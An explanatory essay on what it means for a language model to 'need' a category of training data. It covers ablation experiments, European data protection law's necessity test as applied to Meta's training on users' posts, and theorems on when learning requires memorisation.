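# Testing whether a category of pretraining data is needed for an AI capability

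## What it means for training data to be needed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text and other data. Some of that material is contested, such as people's personal posts, abusive language, books still under copyright, and biology papers that could help someone build a weapon. When critics ask developers to leave out such a category, developers often answer that their models need it. People on both sides use "need" loosely, and whether anyone can prove that a model needs the data depends largely on what they mean by the word.

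Meta made the claim about Europeans' posts in June 2024. It planned to train its Llama models on public content from adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It would not ask for their consent, but they could object. Writing for the company in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) said that without such content its models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics". Four days later, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for a delay, Meta added a milder claim to the same page, saying that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

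The privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, called the claim laughable. It argued in 2025 that if 10% of Meta's users agreed to the training, their data would be enough to learn European languages, and that companies such as OpenAI and Mistral were already outdoing Meta without access to social media data. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused in May 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court accepted that Meta had examined alternatives such as synthetic data (computer-generated text) and had credibly shown that they were not equally suitable. The legal scholar Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objected that the court had relied on statements by a Meta product director. Pesch thought that probably nobody, including Meta, knew whether social media data would substantially improve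 Llama.

### How developers train, filter and test a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits a corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text held back from training, so lower is better. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or refuse some requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

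These stages can confuse a comparison between corpora. The paper *It's All Training* (2026), for example, compares a model trained entirely on synthetic text with two others of the same size and design, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Right after pretraining, neither of the web-trained models could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. They might not have learned the format, so this failure is weak evidence about what they knew. The researchers therefore post-trained both on about 100 million tokens of conversations and practice questions, which made the comparison more informative. The model trained on synthetic text still scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests.

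To leave a category out, a developer first has to find it with a filter, which uses either a list of keywords or a classifier, a small model that scores each document. Filters remove some documents they should keep and miss some they should remove. Precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the filter removes. Say a corpus holds 1,000 documents about viruses that infect humans, and a filter removes 1,200 documents, of which 900 are in that category. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. The model may lose useful knowledge because the filter removed 300 harmless documents, and it may still learn what the developer wanted to withhold because the filter missed 100 documents about these viruses.

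Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models with little knowledge of biology closely related to bioweapons, so they prioritized recall. They flagged every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They also built a classifier to recover harmless documents that had been flagged, but for their strictest model they skipped it and removed every flagged document.

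They then ran an ablation, which means training a model again with part of the data removed and comparing it with the original. The two models need to match closely in other respects, so O'Brien and colleagues gave all of theirs the same 6.9-billion-parameter architecture and trained each on 550 billion tokens. Filtering had shrunk the corpus, so they trained the filtered models on slightly more than one full pass of it to reach that total. For a less strictly filtered model, they also filled some of the gap with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Without these documents, that model would have been trained on less science of every kind, and a low biology score would have been hard to interpret.

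### The effect of removing a category

The result of an ablation fits in one line. Let $D$ be the full corpus, $C$ the contested category, and $S$ whatever the developer puts in its place, which may be nothing. Let $A$ be the training recipe: the model's size and design, the number of tokens, the settings, the post-training. $A(D)$ is then the model that comes out, and $m$ is its score on a stated test. The measured effect of removal is

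$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[m(A(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(A((D \setminus C) \cup S))\big]$$

where $D \setminus C$ means the corpus without the category and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random seeds. If higher scores are better, a positive $\Delta$ means that the model does worse without $C$.

Scores are averaged over several runs because training involves chance. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the documents. Two runs on identical data with different seeds end with somewhat different scores, so comparing one run on each corpus mixes the effect of the data with chance. Averaging several runs on each corpus roughly cancels the random variation, and the spread of their scores shows how large that variation is. At the scale of a leading commercial model, though, even one extra pretraining run is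 very expensive, so many published ablations use only one run per corpus.

Everything else in the formula is a choice too. Take $m$. In a second experiment, *It's All Training* describes retraining a model of 600 million parameters without the "reasoning traces" in its data, the worked steps between a question and its answer. The researchers kept the number of tokens, the training steps, the unique examples and the seed the same. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely moved, from 42.2% to 41.8%. On open-ended questions it fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. So did the traces matter? On one score hardly at all, on the other somewhat. (Sharing a seed does not remove the luck, either. Once the data differ the two runs drift apart, and a single pair cannot show how much of the 2.3 points would survive a change of seed.)

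$\Delta$ also depends on the recipe $A$. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models learn which features go with which kinds of thing, found that the most effective mix of data depended on model size. An effect measured on a small model may shrink, grow or vanish in a large one. Any value of $\Delta$ is therefore specific to the corpus, substitute, recipe and score that produced it.

### Four claims that sound alike

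Someone who says that a model needs a category of data may be making any of four claims.

One meaning is that $C$ *contributed* to the capability, so the finished model learned some of it from $C$. This claim is about a particular model's history. It can be true even if removing $C$ would have changed nothing, because the model would have learned the same thing from other documents.

"Needed" can also mean that $C$ *helps at the margin*, that is, $\Delta$ is above zero for a stated corpus, substitute and recipe. Ablations measure this, and Meta's "second-rate experience" is a claim of this kind.

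$C$ is *sufficient* if a model that learns from $C$, with no other source for the capability, reaches a stated score. A category can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. But if some other body of data is sufficient, $C$ is not necessary. noyb makes this argument with its figure of 10%, claiming that the posts of consenting users would be sufficient and that Meta could therefore do without everyone else's.

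Finally, $C$ may be *necessary*. That is much the strongest of the four, and it needs its quantifiers written out. Fix a threshold $\tau$, the score that counts as having the capability. Fix the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted substitutes and the set $\mathcal{A}_B$ of recipes that fit within a budget $B$, where the budget also has to pay for the substitute. Then $C$ is necessary if

$$m(A'((D \setminus C) \cup S)) < \tau \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{S} \text{ and every } A' \in \mathcal{A}_B$$

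This definition of "needed" counts the random seed as part of the training recipe instead of averaging results over seeds, because a developer who can afford five training runs can keep the best one.

People who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about necessity if they specify these terms differently. With an unlimited budget, hardly any category would be necessary, because a developer could pay thousands of people to write a replacement. It is harder to decide whether the permitted substitutes include a search tool, or synthetic text from a model that was itself trained on $C$. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when a prompt supplied it, so a product with search may have a capability that the model's parameters lack. People can also disagree about what $C$ includes. Fratta wrote of public content that Europeans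 share "on our services and others", which covers far more than Facebook and Instagram.

Researchers also confuse showing that data helps with showing that it is necessary. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of reasoning in models with under a billion parameters, reports careful ablations that left out one dataset at a time and measured the change in loss on test sets for code, mathematics and general knowledge. Wikipedia added little to mathematics or code, but the paper calls it "necessary as a structured and reliable source of factual knowledge". This kind of experiment can show that Wikipedia helps at the margin. Showing that it is necessary would require trying and failing to supply the same facts from other sources.

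Research on data minimisation has a similar gap. Under this principle of European data protection law, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for a purpose (the law has its own test of necessity). In *SoK*, a survey of the technical work, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) observe that the strict legal wording becomes, in practice, a continuous trade-off between privacy and performance. Researchers often measure the performance side as the drop in accuracy from a reference model, which is $\Delta$. The size of the drop doesn't by itself determine whether the data were necessary or only useful, so someone has to choose $\tau$.

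### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants a model that understands Slovene slang and sets a threshold of 70% on a 1,000-question test. The contested category is social media posts by Slovene users who have not opted in to training. The developer trains three models on each of several corpora. All scores below are made up.

| Corpus | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | $\Delta$ |
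|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus, contested posts included | 78 | 81 | 81 | 80 | – |
| Posts removed, ordinary Slovene web pages added | 62 | 65 | 62 | 63 | 17 |
| Posts removed, film subtitles added | 68 | 66 | 67 | 67 | 13 |
| Posts removed, subtitles and opted-in users' posts added | 74 | 71 | 74 | 73 | 7 |
| Contested posts alone | 30 | 32 | 31 | 31 | – |

The fourth row shows that the model does not need the posts, at least for a threshold of 70%, though the developer might have concluded that it does after the substitutes in the second and third rows failed. The posts still have a marginal benefit of 7 points over the best substitute. They are not sufficient, since a model trained only on them scores 31%. They probably contributed to the full model's ability to understand slang, including expressions it would otherwise have learned from the subtitles.

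If the threshold is 78% instead, none of the models trained without the posts reaches it, so the posts may be needed after all, but the only evidence for this is three failures. The fourth row also shows why it helps to train with several seeds, since its gap from the full corpus is 4, 10 or 7 points depending on the seed.

### Why necessity is easier to refute than to prove

A category of data $C$ is needed if no model can reach the threshold without it, whatever permitted substitute and training recipe within budget are used. A single model that reaches the threshold without $C$ would refute this. If an ablated model falls short, that rules out only the substitute and recipe used to train it, and another attempt might succeed with better data or a better method. As long as the sets of possible substitutes and recipes are open-ended, no finite number of failures can prove that $C$ is needed.

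Failed attempts to produce the capability without the data are still some evidence that the data is needed. If several well-funded teams with strong incentives to succeed had all failed, it would start to seem likely that the data is needed. Two half-hearted attempts by a developer who would rather keep the data are much weaker evidence. If a rule names the permitted alternatives, such as three particular datasets and one training recipe with fixed seeds, a developer could test them all and establish whether the data is needed, but only relative to that list.

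A successful model refutes the claim that $C$ is needed only if it was really trained without $C$, which depends on the filter's recall, and scores well on the capability in dispute. The rivals of Meta that noyb mentioned may meet neither condition. A rival could beat Llama overall and still be poor at regional languages or trending topics, the areas for which Meta had claimed to need the posts. The rivals had also probably trained on comparable data. Fratta wrote that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, and Pesch thinks it plausible that several of the relevant models, if not all, learned from public posts on LinkedIn and X.

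Meta had the harder case to make and offered little public evidence for it. According to two people who attended the Cologne hearing and spoke to Pesch, the judges suggested that Meta begin with data from only one of its platforms. Meta replied that this was impossible. Comparing a model trained that way with a later one trained on data from both platforms would at least have been a rough ablation. It could have measured how much the second platform's posts added. With such a measurement, a developer can argue that the benefit outweighs the intrusion without having to claim that no alternative exists.

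Evidence on other categories takes several forms. Theorems can cover every recipe of a given kind, under simplifying assumptions about the data. Retraining a model or building one on substitutes tests particular choices of $S$ and $A$. Scaling laws and data attribution estimate what a category adds without fully retraining a model for every question, and court records show what developers thought the data was worth.

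## What the law means by necessary

Whether a model needs a category of data depends on the threshold, the permitted substitutes and the budget, and someone has to choose them. For personal data in Europe, the law makes part of that choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including public posts and names on scraped web pages, and two of its rules turn on the word "necessary". (US copyright law has a separate question about "reasonably necessary" copying.)

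Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires that personal data used for any purpose be adequate, relevant and limited to what that purpose requires. Article 6(1) also requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collecting it to training on it. A developer that scrapes billions of web pages can't realistically get consent, the best-known ground, from everyone who appears on them. Private developers therefore mostly rely on Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that is necessary for a "legitimate interest".

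A developer that relies on this ground must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh it. The interest is usually easy to show. According to *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), offering a chatbot or improving a product can qualify, and the motive can be commercial if the project is lawful. Necessity is harder to show, and the GDPR does not define it.

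### The Court of Justice on less intrusive means

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, worked out the necessity condition in cases unrelated to training AI. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, cites several of them in its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

In one of these cases Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, objected to Germany's central register of foreign residents. The Court ruled in 2008 that the register could be necessary for applying residence law, provided that it held only the data needed for that purpose and that centralising the data made enforcement more effective. Keeping named records to compile statistics could not be necessary, because anonymous data would be enough. Two years later the Court struck down EU rules on publishing the names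 of people who received farm subsidies, partly because the EU institutions had not considered ways of publishing less.

In Huber's case, Advocate General Poiares Maduro advised the Court that an alternative need only "be able to perform adequately", even if the central register was more effective or convenient than local ones. The Court has since used a stricter standard for alternatives. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it asked whether the company's interests "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights less.

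For a training corpus, the difference is large. On Maduro's test, an alternative succeeds if its score reaches a fixed threshold $\tau$ for adequate performance. If the alternative has to work just as effectively, the threshold rises to the score of the model trained on everything, $m(A(D))$. In the invented example of Slovene slang, the full corpus gave 80% and the best substitute 73%. On Maduro's test, a developer for whom 70% is adequate would not need the contested posts, because the substitute scored above that. Under a literal reading of "just as effectively", the developer would need them, because nothing else it tried reached 80%.

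The Court probably doesn't mean that a category is necessary whenever it beats its best substitute by a point, though its wording, read literally, implies this. In the 2023 case, Advocate General Rantos advised that processing is not necessary merely because it is useful to the company. Effectiveness also depends on the purpose. If the developer wants a chatbot that can hold an ordinary conversation with Slovene teenagers, a model scoring 73% might do that just as well as one scoring 80%. The word "reasonably" also allows cost to be considered, so a developer presumably doesn't have to commission a billion words of new Slovene text.

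None of these cases depended on a test score, so the Court did not have to decide how large a drop in score makes an alternative less effective. *Opinion on Guidelines on processing of personal data*, a response by the Turkish business association TÜSİAD to draft EDPB guidance, complained that businesses could interpret "reasonably" and "just as effectively" in different ways, and asked for criteria and examples. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted in November 2026, keeps both expressions in its summary of the test.

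A 2024 case bears more directly on social media posts. The Dutch tennis association had passed members' details to sponsors for marketing, and the Court suggested that it could have asked the members first, which would have limited the disclosure to people who agreed. noyb makes the same kind of argument about Meta, that the posts of consenting users would be enough. The EDPB mentions the tennis case when it discusses data that a company holds about its own users, while noting that the case concerned disclosure to third parties. A company that can already contact its users can ask them for permission, an option that a web scraper lacks. But for Meta, asking is equally effective only if the posts of those who agree can train a comparable model, and nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

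### What regulators expect of AI developers

The Irish data protection authority asked for the EDPB's opinion in September 2024, three months after it asked Meta to delay its training. The EDPB told national authorities to assess necessity by checking whether the processing would serve the developer's purpose and whether a less intrusive way of achieving it exists. It also told them to pay particular attention to how much personal data the developer uses.

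The opinion uses both thresholds, though. One sentence calls for comparing the planned volume of personal data with less intrusive alternatives that may reasonably be available to achieve the purpose "just as effectively". The next treats personal data as unnecessary if the developer could pursue its purpose with a model that involves none, without requiring that model to be equally good. If a model trained without personal data is slightly worse, the developer could pass or fail the necessity test depending on which sentence an authority applies.

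A developer could also alter documents instead of leaving them out. According to the EDPB, technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer meet the necessity condition, even if they don't make the data anonymous. In an ablation, the substitute $S$ could then be the same documents with names and addresses replaced. A developer that compared its full corpus only with one missing every such document would have overlooked this obvious alternative.

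The CNIL approaches necessity in much the same way but adds two details. It expects developers to judge necessity with the information they have, which is less demanding than proving that no alternative could ever work. It also tells them to take account of new techniques that need less personal data, so a category could be necessary in 2024 and unnecessary in 2026 if someone publishes a better filter or a better way of generating synthetic text in the meantime.

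UK law uses nearly the same test, and the UK regulator has already changed its position in response to evidence about alternatives. In a January 2024 consultation on web scraping, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that most training of generative AI was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides, and that it had seen little evidence that smaller, proprietary databases could replace it. Respondents then pointed to other sources, such as publishers that collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. That December, the ICO still regarded legitimate interests as the only available legal ground for training on scraped data under current practices, but it now expected developers to demonstrate that scraping was necessary. The respondents had shown that licensed data exist, but the ICO left it to developers to determine whether a model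 trained on them performs as well.

The EU's most detailed guidance on scraping, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is still a draft, published for consultation in July. The board recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything, define precisely what they want, and exclude websites that structurally contain certain types of data. After collection, they could filter the corpus again and replace some or all of the real data. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, a law firm's commentary, adds that under the draft, avoiding scraping "a wide part of the internet" may be crucial for necessity. Another firm's commentary, Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, interprets the draft as requiring developers to demonstrate that no less intrusive and equally effective alternative exists.

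No experiment can demonstrate necessity while the list of alternatives stays open-ended. A developer also can't measure what personal data contribute if it can't find them in its corpus. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the draft with recognizing that a developer may not always know what it has collected, but objects that its duties do not always reflect this. Such a developer could still compare sources, for example by training with and without public forums, which would at least show which kinds of website contribute enough to justify the intrusion.

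### What the Cologne court accepted

The consumer organisation that took Meta to court in Cologne had asked for an urgent order, and the court ruled on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to start training on Europeans' posts. In urgent German proceedings, a party only has to show that its version of the facts is more likely than not, and may do so with a sworn statement.

The court accepted Meta's account of the alternatives without a comparison between a model trained on the posts and one trained without them. That account rested largely on a product director's statements. The court also had no doubt that training requires large amounts of data, which nobody could reliably and completely anonymise.

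Training does require large amounts of data, but this gives Meta's argument only limited support, because a developer may need trillions of tokens without needing these particular ones. Meta had publicly argued that the posts teach regional languages, cultures and trending topics. Comparing two small models, one trained with a sample of German posts and the other with the same number of tokens from German web pages, could have measured that benefit. The point about anonymisation is also weaker than it seems, because an alternative can be less intrusive without being perfectly anonymous.

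The judges could hardly have ordered such an experiment in the time they had. The ruling establishes that Meta's account was good enough for an urgent hearing, but as evidence of what Llama needs, it is only about as strong as the statements the court relied on.

### The stricter condition for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act has a narrower test that a developer could check more easily. It covers what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as data on health, religion and ethnic origin. The GDPR prohibits processing these unless a specific exception applies, so a legitimate interest alone is not enough. But a developer may need, for instance, to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether its software discriminates against some of them.

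As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where this was "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not effectively serve the purpose. They also had to restrict access to the data, delete it once they had corrected the bias, and record why other data would not have worked.

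Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and wants to know whether the software marks down people with disabilities. The company could first build a deliberately biased version and check whether an audit with synthetic applicants detects the bias. If the audit detects it reliably, the company has a good reason not to collect real health records. If the audit misses a bias that real records reveal, the company has evidence of necessity that a regulator can examine.

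Necessity can be tested here because the law names both the purpose and the main substitutes. The EDPB uses similar wording for personal data in general. Under data minimisation, a developer may process personal data to avoid bias and errors if it has specifically identified that purpose and other data could not effectively achieve it. A tester can measure whether data is necessary for detecting bias against disabled applicants far more easily than whether it is necessary for a good general-purpose model.

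### Attempts to compute what is necessary

Computer scientists have tried to turn the legal principle into a calculation. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024), Ganesh, Tran and colleagues treat minimisation as an optimisation problem. Picture a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, such as age or income. The developer may delete any cell, and wants to keep as few as possible without making the model much worse. If $K$ is the set of cells it keeps, $L(K)$ the loss of a model trained on them, and $L(\text{all})$ the loss of a model trained on the full table, the problem is

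$$\min_K |K| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(K) - L(\text{all}) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest increase in loss that the developer will tolerate. With $\alpha = 0$, the smaller dataset must be just as effective as the full one. A larger $\alpha$ comes closer to Maduro's adequate performance.

Finding an exact solution is impractical for all but tiny tables. A table with 1,000 people and 10 facts about each has 10,000 cells, so there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible choices of $K$, and checking each one means training a model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore adapted several approximate methods and tested how much data each could remove. They also tested whether removing the data protected people, and often it protected them less than one might expect. Facts about a person tend to be related, so an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a deleted value from those that remain. For example,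 an attacker might estimate a person's deleted income from their job, age and postcode.

This matters for the legal test because regulators want the less intrusive alternative, which is not necessarily the smallest dataset. Staab and colleagues' survey of minimisation research separates necessity, proportionality and accountability, which people often conflate. Necessity concerns whether a model can do without the data, and proportionality concerns whether the amount is proportionate to the risk for the people concerned. Accountability means the developer must be able to show a regulator how it reached its answers. A formula that counts cells and compares losses addresses only necessity, and only once someone has chosen $\alpha$. Because it counts every cell equally, it would treat keeping a person's shoe size and keeping their HIV status as equally intrusive.

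The EDPB expects developers to assess necessity before they process the data. But calculating $L(\text{all})$ in the formula requires a model trained on the full corpus, as does an ablation, so a developer would have to process all the data to find out whether it was allowed to. Pilot studies partly solve this problem. A developer could train small models on posts from volunteers, or collect data in stages and stop when a scaling curve suggests that more would add little, but in either case it would have to extrapolate to a larger model.

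### Does minimisation suit general-purpose models?

Industry groups object that the principle is a poor fit for general-purpose models because it assumes that a company has a purpose and can pick out the data that serve it. The developer of such a model doesn't know what people will use it for, and can't say in advance which of a billion documents will help with a tax question or a poem. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310269*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that limiting dataset size can harm performance, safety, quality and fairness. It recommends counting as "necessary" the large volumes of data needed to train robustly, produce good outputs and reduce bias.

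The objection has some force, because nobody can show that one blog post is necessary to a model trained on trillions of tokens, and nearly every post, taken individually, is not. If regulators applied the test document by document, a developer would have to discard almost everything, even though each document was dispensable only because the others were there. It is more sensible to test a category or a source. The submission also points out that the CNIL does not regard a large training set as a breach of data minimisation in itself.

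Data minimisation limits personal data, and an enormous corpus can contain relatively little of it. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones where the actual details may not matter, and gives training a language model as an example. A developer could do this without giving up the volume of data that industry says it needs. Text about living politicians is harder to treat this way, since a model that has learned invented names for them will be little use for questions about politics.

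If anything that improves a general-purpose model counted as necessary, the necessity test would also exclude almost nothing, since almost any clean text improves such a model a little. The CNIL accepts that developers may not know a model's eventual uses, and recommends that they then state their objective in developing it, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. Developers can easily do this, but such an objective supplies neither a test $m$ nor a threshold $\tau$. A developer that wants its claim of necessity taken seriously would have to be more specific, as Meta was when it mentioned regional languages.

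### Why necessary data may still be off limits

Even if a developer's experiments show that no alternative works nearly as well, the developer still has to weigh its interest against the interests of the people in the data. The CNIL gives the example of an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on conversations between clients and their coaches. Better data for that purpose would be hard to find, but the clients expect confidentiality, so in the CNIL's view the platform needs their consent.

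The Court of Justice was similarly cautious in the 2023 Meta case. It did not rule out improving a product as a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it.

The size of a measured effect belongs in this weighing rather than in the test of necessity, which has a yes-or-no answer. The CNIL says that greater expected benefits make the developer's interest more likely to prevail. A two-point gain in understanding slang would count for less than a large gain in transcribing the speech of people with disabilities. The factors on the other side are the sensitivity of the data, the presence of children, and what people could reasonably expect when they posted. The EDPB lets developers improve the balance with safeguards that go beyond their existing duties,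 such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts or a delay between collecting data and using them.

The Cologne court decided the balancing test in Meta's favour. It gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and to leave out identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private. These considerations are separate from whether Llama needed the posts, so a different court could accept Meta's evidence on necessity and still rule against it on the balancing test.

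### The proposed rule for AI training

EU legislators may soon make developers' legal position more secure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes a new GDPR article stating that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission's draft kept the word "necessary" and an exception for cases where people's rights override the developer's interest. The member states agreed on their own version, Article 88bis, in the Council on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interests for training, and that the article would write this legally disputed practice into law.

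People disagree about how much the Council's text would change. noyb reads it as an automatic assumption that an AI company's interest prevails, and argues that the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, would apply even without it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the legal basis would remain Article 6, but calls that basis shaky. If so, a developer would still have to show necessity, and the dispute would mostly be about how to balance the interests. If noyb is right about how authorities would apply the article, developers would have little reason to measure what personal data add to a model.

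The article is not yet law. The Council's text is a negotiating position, and talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has one too, which Rudl expects in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Until the article becomes law, developers have to satisfy Article 6(1)(f) as it stands.

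## Theorems on when a model must memorise its data

A mathematical proof, unlike a series of failed experiments, can cover every training recipe, including ones nobody has thought of, but only for data with a simple, known structure. The few proofs of this kind concern whether an accurate model has to memorise individual training examples or could learn general patterns and forget the rest.

Whether an accurate model must memorise its training data matters when that data is contested, because language models do retain some of it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an attack that, by its inventors' estimate, could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of the 2023 model behind ChatGPT, including personal addresses. If every accurate model had to memorise such data, developers could reasonably call the memorisation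 unavoidable.

### The long tail

Feldman (2019) started this line of work in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* by observing that real datasets contain many rare kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings, and each combination forms a small group of similar images. A few groups are common and many are rare (the "long tail"), so in a training set of $n$ examples, many groups appear exactly once. Feldman calls these examples singletons.

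A learner, meaning any procedure that turns a training set into a model, memorises an example's label if the model gets the example right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise. For example $i$ in dataset $D$, the amount of memorisation is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \text{ after training on } D] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \text{ after training on } D \setminus \{i\}]$$

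This is the effect of removal, $\Delta$, for a category that contains a single example, with that same example as the test.

Suppose the learner can't predict a group's label until it has seen a member of the group. If only one of the $n$ training examples comes from a group, memorising its label is worthwhile when the group makes up about $1/n$ of all data, because more members will probably turn up later. If the group is far rarer, memorising the label almost never helps. But the learner can't distinguish these two kinds of group from one example, so it has to memorise the labels of both or lose accuracy on the more common groups.

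Feldman's theorem puts a price on not memorising. For every learner,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{opt} + f_1 \cdot W_1$$

where $\text{err}$ is the learner's expected error on new data and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any learner could achieve from $n$ examples. $W_1$ is the expected number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong, and $f_1$ is the average share of all data that comes from a group, given that the group appeared once in training.

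### A small numerical case

Feldman describes a dataset with only two kinds of group, which is easy to work through for 1,000 training examples. Each kind supplies half the data. A coin flip gives each group one of two labels, so knowing one group's label doesn't help predict another's.

| | Uncommon groups | Very rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of all data, per group | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
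| Groups expected exactly once in training | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new data from those groups | 18.4% | 0.05% |

A learner achieves the lowest possible error, about 34%, by memorising every label it sees and guessing for the groups it hasn't seen. If it also guesses for the 684 singletons, it gets half of them wrong and its error rises by about 9 points, almost entirely because of the 184 uncommon groups. If it could recognise those 184, it could ignore the other 500 and its error would rise by only 0.025 points. Since it can't, it has to memorise all 684 labels, even though about 500 of them barely reduce its error.

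Here $f_1$ is about 0.027%, so a learner that gets 500 singletons wrong loses 13.5 percentage points. This agrees with Feldman's figure of more than 13 points for a learner that fits only half of such a dataset.

The result depends heavily on the uncommon groups. If they were replaced with five large groups that each supplied 10% of the data, the training set would still contain about 500 singletons, but ignoring them all would raise the error by only 0.025 percentage points. A dataset can therefore contain many singletons that a model doesn't need to memorise. Feldman also calculated the effect of ignoring singletons for a more realistic long tail, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten possible labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that doesn't fit them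 has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

Limiting memorisation also reduces accuracy more for some populations than for others. Differential privacy, which restricts how much any one example can change a model, is one such limit. In one of Feldman's calculations, a cap on memorisation lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for a population with 50,000 training examples and by 3.5 points for an equally varied population with 10,000.

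### Testing the theory on image classifiers

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining a model many times without each example in turn. For 50,000 images, that would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs far fewer. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training images. About 2,800 of the models had therefore trained on any given image and about 1,200 had not. They scored each image's memorisation by comparing how often the two groups labelled it correctly, using the same 4,000 models for every image.

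They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and found that about 32% of its training images had a score of at least 0.3. Retraining without those images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. Random removal also takes out about a third of the memorised images, which probably accounts for much of the 2.6-point drop and may explain why the gap is only 0.8 points.

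Feldman and Zhang's second test was closer to the theory. They searched CIFAR-100 for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on just one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, average accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The theory predicts this, since a memorised example should help mainly with its own small group.

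Several facts weaken the result somewhat. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, a side effect of how people had collected the images, although more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than these. Feldman and Zhang had also chosen the training images for their effect on this test set, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on new photographs. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class.

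*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports the first test of the theory on language tasks. The test used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

### When a model must retain irrelevant details

Memorising one of 100 possible labels takes less than seven bits, far less than a model must retain to reproduce someone's address. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, every learner with nearly optimal accuracy must retain training examples almost in full, including details irrelevant to the task.

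One of their tasks is a simplified version of what language models do. Each group has its own reference string of $d$ random bits. A training example is the group's name followed by the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped at random. Given another such beginning, the model has to predict the next bit. The flips are noise, so knowing which bits flipped in a training example doesn't help the model predict.

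Let $X_S$ be the singletons in the training set, $M$ the trained model and $P$ a full description of the data source, including every reference string. The theorem states that as a learner's error approaches the optimum,

$$I(X_S; M \mid P) = (1 - o(1)) \, H(X_S \mid P)$$

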